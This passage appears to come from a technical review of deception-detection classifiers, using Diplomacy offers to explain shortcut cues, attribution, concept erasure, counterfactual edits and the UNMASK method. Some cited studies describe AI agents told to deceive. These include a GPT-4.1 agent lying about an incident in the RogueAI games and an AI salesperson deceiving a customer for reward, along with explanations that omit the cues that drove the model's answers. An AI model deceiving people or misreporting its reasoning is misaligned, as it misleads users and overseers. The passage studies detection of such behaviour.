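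Peskov and colleagues also compared the lies their best model caught with those the players caught. Of the 207 lies, players caught 42 and the model caught 38, but both caught only 10 of the same ones. (The model's F1 scores imply that it caught nearly half the lies, far more than 38, so these counts may come from a different run or setting.) Five of the 10 lies that both caught contained the word "support". The researchers conclude that lies are easier to detect when liars get into specifics, but five messages are little evidence for that.

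Their remark about promises is more relevant to the worry about generous offers. They write that the models seemed better than players at not falling for "vague excuses or fantastical promises in the future". In one lie that only the model caught, a player apologises for an earlier betrayal and proposes an alliance that would let everyone share in a draw. A model that simply flagged grand promises would catch such lies too. We can't rule out that the model did this, because the paper doesn't report how many honest players made equally grand promises or how often the model flagged them.

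Players did better on lies they could check by talking to someone else. One sender denied saying something that Turkey had reported, but the recipient was also talking to Turkey and didn't believe the denial. The model never received those other conversations, so it couldn't use this evidence. Context within a conversation did help. When France told Austria that it was worried about an alliance between Russia and Turkey, the single-message model classified the message as truthful. The context model correctly classified it as a lie because it also had the preceding question, which was about whether Austria and Turkey were cooperating.

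### Later models on the same data

Later work on the dataset hasn't made the missing comparisons. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) combines BERT with word features and game features, such as the season and the difference in score, and reaches a macro F1 of 0.60. It reports a result for BERT with game features (0.547), but none for game features alone. Its simplest baseline, which counts words, has a macro F1 of 0.39, worse than flagging nothing (about 0.48) and much worse than the 0.54 that Peskov and colleagues got from a bag of words. A limited model has to be trained as carefully as the full one, or the comparison will overstate the full model's advantage.

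Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, gave GPT-4 the board and the conversation and had it revise an earlier model's guesses using AI-written feedback. On 915 messages from one test game, its lie F1 was about 0.30, against 0.25 for the human players. They varied the feedback and the models but always provided the board and the conversation together, so it is unknown how much each contributed. Peskov and colleagues' best model scored 0.318 on these messages and 0.270 on both test games. Scores evidently depend a good deal on the messages tested, so the full and limited models need to be tested on the same ones.

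Kuwar and colleagues write that about 4.5% of the dataset's messages are lies. That would be roughly 780 lies, which matches neither of the conflicting counts of 842 and 887. The 4.5% may describe only the training games, where 591 of 13,132 messages are lies. They also write that "true" in the data files marks a lie. It almost certainly marks honesty, because nine of the eleven messages in the sample conversation on the dataset's own page, *Diplomacy*, are marked "true".

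The missing baselines would be easy to run. The released files include the score difference, the year and season, and each message's position in the game, so anyone could train a model on these alone. Timing might be a strong cue. In one game, Italy falsely promised every remaining player a shared draw in 1907, and that year had the most lies.

### RogueAI: style alone beats human judges

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent case in which a very limited model does well. At an Italian science festival, visitors asked two AI agents up to four questions each about a fictional incident, such as a stolen password, and then decided which agent to shut off. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, but one had instructions to tell the truth and the other had permission to deceive. Visitors picked the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 games (56.6%).

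A logistic regression model identified the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time using only four style markers: the number of words, hedging expressions such as "perhaps", question marks and ellipses. The deceptive agent hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful one, and asked questions back three times as often. Its answers were slightly shorter, at 71 words against 75. Choosing the agent that wrote less was right 60.8% of the time, although the difference between that and the human score is small enough to be due to chance.

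None of these markers depends on what the agents claimed. So if a classifier read the full transcripts and scored 75%, we would have no reason to think it had compared the agents' stories with the facts of the case. Candussio and colleagues didn't train such a classifier, so we can't tell from the pilot how much one would rely on style.

The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair. The regression model was trained on hundreds of labeled games, while players got no training and learned the answer only after they had chosen. The labels also come from the agents' roles. The deceptive agent was free to tell the truth, so the markers may reflect how GPT-4.1 writes when its instructions permit deception, even in honest answers. The researchers caution that the results may not carry over to other models or languages. There were only three scenarios, and the training and test sets both seem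 to include games from all of them. Training on two scenarios and testing on the third would be a simple test of whether the style of deception carries over to a new scenario.

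## Using explanations to find cues the classifier may rely on

A partial-input baseline can only test cues that the researcher thought to isolate. Explanation methods are meant to show what the trained classifier responds to, so they may reveal cues that nobody expected.

### Scoring each word of an offer

Attribution methods give each word a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's score. The simplest is leave-one-out, which deletes a word, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls. It can miss cues that duplicate each other. Suppose France writes "My army will support you into Belgium, and I want nothing for it", and either "Belgium" or "nothing" would be enough for a high score. Deleting just one of them leaves the score unchanged, so leave-one-out gives both words zero.

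Integrated gradients avoids this by fading in the whole message. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when one input number changes slightly.

1. Choose a baseline that stands for "no information", such as a message in which every word's vector is all zeros.
2. Create *m* inputs that move from the baseline to the real message in equal steps.
3. At each step, compute the gradient of the score for each word's vector.
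4. Average each word's gradients and multiply the result by the difference between the word's real vector and its baseline vector.

As a formula, where *f* is the score, *x* the message and *b* the baseline, the attribution for word *i* is:

(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ᵢ *f*(*b* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*)), with *k* running from 1 to *m*

In a toy version of the French offer, *p* and *q* are the strengths of "Belgium" and "nothing", from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the real message. The score is *p* + *q* − *pq*, so either word alone can raise it to 1. The gradient for each word is 1 minus the strength of the other.

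| Step | Strength of both words | Score | Gradient for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The gradients average 0.375 over four steps and 0.495 over a hundred. With enough steps, each word gets 0.5, and the words together account for the whole rise in the score.

An attribution shows which word matters to the classifier, but not why. A high attribution for "Belgium" could reflect evidence or a shortcut, as with "Budapest" in the bag-of-words model.

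### Planting shortcuts to test attribution methods

To check whether an attribution is right, researchers need to know what the classifier uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that they can establish this by planting a shortcut, but not by asking people to mark the important words.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted made-up marker words into film reviews and online comments and labelled each altered example according to its markers. Adding these examples made each training set 20% larger. BERT trained on the enlarged sets got nearly every marked test example right, while a model trained on the original data got only half of them right, as if guessing. The BERT model trained with markers must therefore have been using them, so a good attribution method should rank them above all other words.

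The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were markers, for BERT on short film-review sentences. LIME, another common method, hides random sets of words (3,000 times here) and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores.

| Method | One marker decides the label | A marker counts only if another is present | The order of two markers decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
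| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, mask marker as baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros as baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Average of the gradient's numbers | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The simplest method, which measures the length of the gradient vector at the real message, did best. Integrated gradients did much worse, and its results depended heavily on the baseline. But on an LSTM, when the shortcut involved two markers, gradient length found only about half the markers and integrated gradients did better.

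Bastings and colleagues' markers completely determined the label, whereas real cues are usually weaker. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested a more natural shortcut by placing actors' names in about 0.3% of the film reviews used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each name appeared only in reviews with one label. When the researchers inserted the name from the negative reviews into positive ones, accuracy on the positive reviews fell from 84% to 54%. In Peskov and colleagues' Diplomacy training games, 0.3% would be about 40 messages, so one player's habits could plausibly create a shortcut.

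LIME again separated the planted names from ordinary ones better than integrated gradients did. Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the shortcut to a few attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between words. Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, but by 6 when those heads were switched off. Switching them off had little effect on reviews that kept their original names. This is stronger evidence that the model relied on the names than a highlighted word is, because the researchers changed the model and its behaviour changed.

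### Highlighted cues that the model ignores

Bastings and colleagues did not test whether the methods also highlight markers when a model does not use them. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this on image classifiers that told cats from dogs. In one training set, a watermark appeared on 80% of dog images and 20% of cat images. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared.

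Only the models trained on the first set learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, and they did much worse when it stopped predicting the animal. Yet all five attribution methods behaved much like an edge detector and highlighted the watermark in every model, including models trained without it. The presence of a watermark explained at least 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area, while the watermark's link to the label explained at most 3%.

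Text methods have biases of their own, though they may not share exactly this weakness. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that attribution methods applied to BERT and the newer ModernBERT favour certain words and positions. A striking phrase such as "I want nothing for it" could therefore get a high attribution score even if the classifier makes little use of it. A sensible control is to run the same method on a second classifier, trained on data where the phrase is equally common in lies and honest messages. If the phrase scores just as high there, its score is weak evidence that the original classifier relies on it.

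Unexpected shortcuts are even harder to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Attribution methods could identify the tag if the researchers knew to test images containing it, but the methods struggled with the blur. They also produced false positives. In a dog-breed task, the similarity between the attributions and the tag's location was 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag, and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that didn't.

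The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, with or without explanations of its decisions. People reliably rejected the faulty models only if they had been warned about possible shortcuts and had explanations based on named concepts. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, using a different measure, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

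Generosity is probably more like the blur than the tag, because it depends on the whole offer and not on any one word.

### Removing generosity from the classifier's vectors

Concept erasure suits a property like this better, because it works on *C*, the 768-number vector that represents the whole message in a BERT-style classifier. The researcher labels some messages as generous or not, averages the vectors in each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction *w*. The next step removes the part of *C* that lies along *w*:

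*C*′ = *C* − ((*C*·*w*)/(*w*·*w*)) *w*

The output layer then scores *C*′, and the researcher measures how much the predictions change.

The arithmetic is easier with two numbers than with 768. Let *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *C* = (2, 1). Then *C*·*w* = 2 and *w*·*w* = 1, so *C*′ = (0.8, −0.6). The table shows two possible output layers. Each multiplies the vector by its weights to get the log-odds of deception.

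| Output weights | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

*C* is the same vector in both cases, so generosity is equally easy to read from it. But the output layer with weights (0.8, −0.6) doesn't use generosity, so removing it from *C* doesn't change the score.

The same thing happens in real models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a simple model to read grammatical properties from BERT's vectors, then removed each property and checked how well BERT could still predict words. The simple model could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet BERT's accuracy was 94% both before and after they removed this information. When they removed the word's broad part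 of speech, such as noun or verb, accuracy fell to 62%.

Accuracy could also fall just because the procedure damaged the vector. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions, which should lower accuracy less if the property matters, and checked whether adding the property back restored accuracy. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and found that the original removal method failed the random-direction control in two of them. That method fits and deletes one direction after another. In those two experiments it deleted more than 700, which left little of a 768-number vector intact. The averaging method described above removed at most 45 directions and passed the control. When it removed grammatical relations, accuracy fell to 79%, compared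 with 94% when the same number of random directions were removed.

Random directions do not guard against another error, which matters especially for generous offers. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trained RoBERTa to detect contradictions without letting it use negation as a cue. They then erased negation by the repeated-deletion method. This should not have affected accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure, because the fitted directions had picked up signs of contradiction as well as negation.

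If most generous offers in a dataset are lies, a "generous offer" direction will probably also capture other signs of lying. Removing it could then change the scores of a classifier that doesn't use generosity. Averaging doesn't solve this, because the average generous message would also be more deceptive. It is better to fit the direction on honest messages only, so that differences between lies and honest messages can't affect it.

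The direction might still represent something other than generosity. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained simple models to recognise objects from an image network's internal vectors. Models trained on pictures of the object averaged 81% accuracy, while those trained only on pictures that had been mistaken for the object reached 74%. Guessing would give 50%. A direction that separates generous offers from other messages could likewise track message length or the names of supply centres.

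Erasing generosity from *C*, even cleanly, tests only how the output layer uses it. Earlier layers may already have turned generosity into a general sign of suspicion. In CTRL-D, the network would also still receive the offer value through Bait.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

When the detector is a large language model, a researcher can also ask it to explain its verdict. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, did this with three older models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o. The texts were courtroom testimony, descriptions of people the speaker liked or disliked, and the hotel reviews in OpSpam. The researchers counted how often the models' explanations mentioned certain cues, and how often the verdict was correct when they did. The table gives the results for Llama, with the number of cases in brackets.

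| Cue in the stated reason | Courtroom testimony | Descriptions of people | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific detail | 86% (29) | 58% (52) | 65% (1,091) |
| Vagueness | 79% (14) | 31% (16) | 63% (117) |
| Hesitation and filler words | 84% (25) | 61% (28) | not used |
| Justification | 43% (23) | 69% (13) | 42% (27) |

Llama generally treated detail as a sign of honesty, and vagueness and hesitation as signs of lying. This worked fairly well on testimony but badly elsewhere. In the descriptions of people, it cited vagueness for 16 speakers and called all of them deceptive, but 11 were telling the truth. One speaker who complained about a peer without explaining "that whole reason" was probably just talking informally.

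High accuracy when a model cites a cue doesn't show that the cue helped. Llama's best overall accuracy with labelled examples in the prompt was 72% on testimony, 57% on descriptions and 63% on reviews. Its verdicts were hardly more accurate than that when it cited detail, except on testimony. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed. Many of the counts are also small. For example, GPT-4o's perfect accuracy when it cited vagueness in the descriptions is based on two cases.

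Miah and colleagues had the models give the label before the reason, so the written reason can't have led to the label. The reason may describe what led the models to the label, or it may be a plausible account of why someone would distrust such a text.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness et al., 2025) shows that a model's explanations can omit a cue that strongly affects its answers. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time, usually citing skills, traits or age. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, although she was now the older candidate. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

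Their general test changes one concept at a time and measures how much the model's answers change. It then compares this effect with how often the model's explanations mention the concept. A deception detector would be worrying if its explanations mentioned vagueness but its verdicts changed mainly when the offer became more generous.

Asking for the reasoning before the verdict doesn't remove the problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises experiments in which the model often gave the same answer after researchers cut its reasoning short or inserted errors into it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, which makes a single explanation even less reliable.

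### From explanations to candidate cues

Explanations are still useful for deciding what to test. For example, Mistral often cited accuracy in its DeFaBel verdicts, which suggested that it was confusing true statements with honest ones. The search for cues can also be partly automated. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK proposes candidate cues, and *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attributions to choose which words to edit. Those edits revealed models that relied too heavily on names and topical keywords.

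For the French offer, attribution might suggest "Belgium" and "nothing", erasure might suggest generosity, and a language model's explanation might include vagueness. Each is a hypothesis about the classifier, and confirming it requires changing only that cue in the offer. A cue that no explanation mentions may still matter, so offer value is worth testing even if no method identifies it.

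## Editing the offer and watching the score

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier reacts to generous offers is to make an offer less generous and run the classifier again. Two versions of a message that differ in one property, and are otherwise as alike as possible, form a minimal pair. If *f* is the deception score, the effect of the edit is:

effect = *f*(edited message) − *f*(original message)

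### Two edits to one offer

The French player's message to England ends with "and I want nothing for it". Changing "nothing" to "Holland", another supply centre, makes the offer much less generous but keeps its length and grammar. This edit tests how the offer's value affects the classifier's score.

To test whether a classifier responds to evidence of intention, the offer has to stay the same while something else changes. Suppose the French player also writes to Germany. In one version, the player tells Germany that the army in Picardy will stay there this autumn, which fits the promise to England. In the other, the player says the army will move to Burgundy. A unit that moves can't support an attack in the same turn, so the French player must be misleading either England or Germany.

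The scores below are invented, for two classifiers that receive both of France's messages.

| Offer to England | Message to Germany | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want nothing for it" | The army will stay | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| "I want Holland for it" | The army will stay | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| "I ask nothing in return" | The army will stay | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| "I want nothing for it" | The army will go to Burgundy | 0.81 | 0.60 |

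Classifier A's score depends strongly on what France asks for in return and hardly at all on the contradiction, while Classifier B's score depends mainly on the contradiction. Classifier B's score of 0.60 is sensible, since France may be lying to Germany rather than to England.

Classifier B's score also falls when France asks for Holland, but that isn't necessarily a fault. In the earlier example with invented rates, the odds of a lie were about six times as high for a generous offer as for any other message, and Classifier B's odds fall by about that factor. Classifier A's odds fall by a factor of 36, from 4 to 0.11, which is far more than those rates justify.

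The third row is a placebo edit, which changes the wording but not the offer, to show how much the score moves because of wording alone. One placebo isn't enough, because "Holland" is also the name of a territory, and territory names can themselves be wording cues. A proper test would use many messages, vary what the sender wants in return, and include some placebos that add a territory name without changing the deal.

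CTRL-D never gets the message to Germany, so the second edit can't change its score.

### The edited message has no known label

An edited offer has no true label, because no player ever sent it. Suppose the French player in a real game offered support for nothing and was lying. If the same player had asked for Holland in return, they might have meant to keep the bargain, because they would have gained from it. Film reviews don't have this problem, since any reader can check that rewriting a hostile review as a favourable one has changed its label.

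Editing real messages can show how a classifier's score responds to a change, but not whether the new score is right. To test both, researchers can script a scenario and decide what the sender plans to do before anyone writes the message.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, developed a general method for this kind of script and applied it to medical descriptions, CVs and interviews about workplace violence. They object that when people edit texts by hand, the edits only approximate what the text would have been if the facts had been different. Their method starts from an explicit causal model, which specifies which facts influence which others. For the French offer, it would work like this:

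1. Fix the background, including the board, the history between the players and the French player's personality.
2. Choose the plan, which is either to support England or to march to Burgundy.
3. Let the plan influence whatever it would influence in a game, such as the price France asks and what it tells Germany.
4. Have a language model write the messages from these facts, with its random choices switched off.

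The researcher tests generosity by changing the price, keeping the plan and the background the same, and generating the message again. The researcher tests intention by changing the plan and letting whatever depends on it change too. The script contains the label, so it is known in both cases.

The weakness is that the script's author decides how plans affect offers. If the author believes that liars offer too much, the scripted liars will do so, and a classifier can score well by flagging high offers. Toker and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on their scripted data learned the effects built into the script. Such scenarios are therefore safer for testing than for training. The language model may also write differently when it plays a liar, which would add wording cues that human liars don't use.

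Keeping the text identical removes that last problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes test pairs in which an AI salesperson gives identical answers to a customer who asks whether a T-shirt is made of cotton. In the honest version, the AI's instructions mention that the customer is allergic to cotton. In the deceptive version, they tell the AI that it really needs a high reward. Since the answers match, any difference in the score must come from the context. The contexts differ in several words, though, so a detector could still react to "reward" without connecting it to the answer. The two French messages to Germany are a stricter test because they differ only in what the army will do.

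The opposite edit keeps the appearance of deception and removes the intent. *Position* (2026) describes tests in which a language model is sarcastic, plays a game of "wrong answers only", speaks as a medieval peasant or translates somebody else's lie. These all contain false statements but no attempt to mislead. Detectors that used the model's internal activity often raised false alarms. A similar test for offers would have the French player warn England by quoting a suspicious proposal: "Germany says it will support me into Belgium and wants nothing for it." A classifier that flags this as a lie by France is reacting to the quoted offer rather than to France's use of it.

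### Side effects of an edit

The one-word change to the French offer was easy to make by hand. To edit thousands of messages, researchers usually use a language model, which often changes more than they asked for.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading it can be to edit a text and compare its scores. The paper studies reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. In one experiment, the researchers added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, almost certainly because of the corrections, but someone comparing only the scores could conclude that the first letter had a large effect.

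Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changes the property, then changes it back, and the researchers compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites of that review scored −5.6, so the apparent effect vanished. For a generous offer, the calculation would be:

effect of generosity = *f*(made generous again) − *f*(made less generous)

The same two rewrites also provide a placebo. The original and the second rewrite are equally generous, so any difference between their scores must come from side effects:

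side effects = *f*(made generous again) − *f*(original)

Reber and colleagues also tested the method on a sentiment classifier built from a smaller version of BERT. Length should hardly affect whether a review is positive, but they selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the estimated effect of length moved further from zero with a single rewrite but stayed close to zero with two.

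The method assumes that side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. The first assumption could easily fail for offers. A language model asked to make an offer more generous may add warmth ("happy to help!") that it doesn't add when making the offer worse, and the method would then count that warmth as an effect of generosity. Someone should therefore read a sample of the rewrites and measure length and tone in all of them.

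Another design comes from research on AI systems that review scientific papers. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) compares edits that damage a paper's reasoning with edits that leave it intact. Human annotators checked whether each edit affected the paper's soundness, was plausible and was as small as possible. They disagreed most often about edits to conclusions (40%) and findings (33%), partly because inserting a word such as "significant" may or may not change the claim. Some edits to offers will be similarly borderline, such as changing "I will support you" to "I should be able to support you".

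Automated checks can remove many bad edits. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model must leave everything but the targeted feature unchanged, including awkward phrasing, and may report that an edit is impossible. A second model compares each rewrite with the original. If the rewrite fails, a third model tries once to correct it, and the researchers discard it if it fails again. Discarding failed rewrites makes the remaining pairs cleaner but less representative. If generosity is hardest to remove from long, complicated deals, the test will mostly cover short ones.

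### Contrast sets and augmented training data

Researchers in language processing adopted edits like these as a standard test around 2020. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that dataset creators should make small edits to test examples that change the correct label. For example, an astronaut's career "followed a normal progression once she was picked" by NASA. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right.

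Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and found that models did up to 25% worse on them than on the original tests. One person could make 1,000 examples in about a week. They warn that the test can only reveal failures. A model that passes may still fail on an edit that nobody tried.

Unlike contrast sets, adversarial examples edit the text to change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. A test of wording cues in deception resembles an adversarial example, since flattering language shouldn't turn an honest offer into a lie. A true contrast set for offers needs an edit that changes the label, which requires a scripted plan.

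Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used edited texts for training as well as testing. They paid workers 65 cents per film review to reverse its sentiment without making unnecessary changes. A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews was right 80% of the time on new unedited reviews but only 51% on edited ones. BERT's accuracy dropped much less, from 87% to 82%.

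The researchers then trained the models on both versions of each review. The word-based classifier reached 84% on originals and 87% on edited reviews, and BERT reached 89% and 95%. The training worked because editing usually doesn't change a review's subject. The word "horror" had predicted a negative review, but editors had no reason to remove it, so it now appeared equally often with both labels and no longer predicted either.

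The edits were also detectable. A BERT model trained to tell edited reviews from originals was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A deception classifier could likewise score an offer differently because it reads as edited, which is another reason to use placebos.

Later results with augmented data were mixed. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a likely reason, which is that models learn the kinds of edit in their training data and may neglect other evidence. They trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs in which editors had changed the answer by inserting words. This model did better than one trained on ordinary data when the test also used insertions (79% against 75%), but much worse when the answer depended on negation (55% against 69%). They also found that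 the edited data made two known shortcuts, negation and overlapping words, more predictive. A deception classifier trained on offers in which only the price was edited might similarly learn a lot about prices and ignore broken promises.

### How UNMASK finds and tests cues

The methods so far require someone to choose the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK automates that step too. It takes a training set and produces a list of cues that a classifier has been shown to use. They tested it mainly on sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

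1. **Proposing rules.** GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example, such as "the second sentence contains *no*, *not* or *never*". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the examples, and GPT-4o repairs it if necessary. From 5,000 sentence pairs, GPT-4o produced 625 suggestions, and 172 remained after the program removed faulty rules and duplicates.
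2. **Statistical filter.** The program tests whether each pattern is linked to a label, correcting for the number of tests, and repeats the test on examples it had set aside. It measures the link with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The ten best patterns go forward.
3. **Cases where cue and label disagree.** If negation usually means contradiction, the program looks at pairs that contain negation but aren't contradictions. A classifier that relies on negation will wrongly answer "contradiction" more often there than when the pattern is absent.
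4. **Verified edits.** GPT-4o removes the pattern while trying to keep the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without being told what the answer should be, and the program rejects the edit if the label has changed. GPT-4o then gets feedback and tries again.
5. **Paired test.** The program compares the classifier's probability for the suspected label before and after each edit. It confirms a cue if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant at the 1% level.

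One example is a pair of sentences about temples in Nepal. The first says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples may take the form of a pagoda. The second says that "neither" may, because "no one" knows how to build one. GPT-4o changed the second sentence to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The sentences still contradict each other, but the listed negation words are gone.

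### Which cues the models used

The tests confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and they confirmed the same cues in all three training runs of each model. The table shows five of the ten cues.

| Cue | Suspected label | Odds ratio | Average change after removal | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
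| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.4 | −6.7 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 points | No | No |

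Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to argue that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it. They are right in general, but this cue is weak evidence for the point, because BERT may well use it. The average change was larger than for the cue in the row above, which BERT passed. The main difference is that only 27 usable pairs contained this cue, compared with 75 for the other. With 27 pairs, the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, even at the looser 5% level. At the paper's own 1% threshold, it would need about 120 pairs to have an 80% chance.

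RoBERTa's results are more convincing for the three cues that only BERT used. Ravuru and Srivastava report that removing these cues changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points.

They also applied UNMASK to film reviews. The statistical filter found many words linked to a label, such as "excellent" and "terrible", but the paired test confirmed none of the five cues it could test on one dataset and none of the eight on another. Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected this, because sentiment words are how a review expresses its label, whereas word overlap between two sentences has no logical connection to whether one follows from the other. A more direct explanation is that GPT-4o had to remove "excellent" while keeping the review favourable, so the classifier could detect the same opinion from the new wording. BERT evidently didn't depend on those particular words, but it may still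 rely heavily on sentiment words in general. The test used only one model and one training run.

In the tests on toxic online comments, all ten cues affected both models, and derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points in one run. But calling someone an idiot is part of what makes a comment toxic. A paired test can show whether and how strongly a classifier uses a cue, but someone still has to decide whether the cue is fair evidence.

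A human reviewer checked 100 edits that the program had accepted and found that 94 had kept their label. Many of the failures were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely". A larger problem is that GPT-4o normally removed all the detected cues from an example at once (four in the temple example), so the change in probability is an upper limit on what any one cue contributed.

### Repairing the classifier

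The same rules can help remove a shortcut. The program divides the training examples by label and by whether a cue is present, takes equal numbers from each group and retrains the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava compared several ways of doing this. They kept the edited texts out of the training data, citing Joshi and He's finding that such texts can introduce new problems.

The results come from HANS, McCoy and colleagues' test set. A model that always followed the word-overlap rule would score 50%, because the rule gives the right answer for half of the sentence pairs. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. The best method trained the classifier alongside a simple model that used only the cues, so the classifier gained little from learning the cues itself. BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples fell by no more than 1.2 points.

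For toxic comments, the researchers measured accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst, such as toxic comments that mention Christians. For BERT, this accuracy rose from 59% to 72%, slightly above the 70% that earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups. A different method worked best here, and it barely helped with sentence pairs. A repair that works on one task therefore needs testing on deceptive offers before anyone uses it for them.

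### Adding a rule for generosity

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that UNMASK can find only patterns that can be written as a line of code about the input. This excludes the cue that matters most for offers, which is how much the offer is worth. A rule can check for the word "nothing" or "Belgium", but it can't calculate from the text alone how much Belgium is worth to England on a particular board.

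The rule therefore needs access to a value computed from the game. Bait, Wongkamjan and colleagues' estimate of offer value, is a natural choice. For example, a rule could return true when Bait is above 0.03. The statistical filter would then test whether lies are more common above that threshold, first in one set of games and then in another. Splitting the data by game would keep one player's habits from appearing in both halves. The third step would compare how often the classifier wrongly flags honest messages above and below the threshold. This step needs no edits, so anyone with CTRL-D and its data could run it now.

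The edits are harder because CICERO's estimates depend only on orders for the coming turn. Asking for Holland would make the offer worse for England without changing Bait, so the added demand has to be one of those orders. In the earlier worked example, suppose France asks England to pull a fleet back from the North Sea to London this autumn, which lowers CICERO's estimate for England by 0.04 whether or not France keeps its promise.

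| | France asks for nothing | France asks England to pull back |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | 0.24 − 0.19 = 0.05 | 0.20 − 0.19 = 0.01 |
| Switch | 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Edge | 0.18 − 0.13 = 0.05 | 0.20 − 0.13 = 0.07 |

Bait falls below the threshold and Switch stays the same, as intended. But Edge rises, because a treacherous France now also gains an assumed 0.02 from the English retreat, which makes the lie more profitable. If the classifier's score didn't change, the classifier might not respond to Bait or Edge, or their effects might have cancelled out. The program should therefore recompute all three numbers after every edit and keep only pairs in which Switch and Edge barely change.

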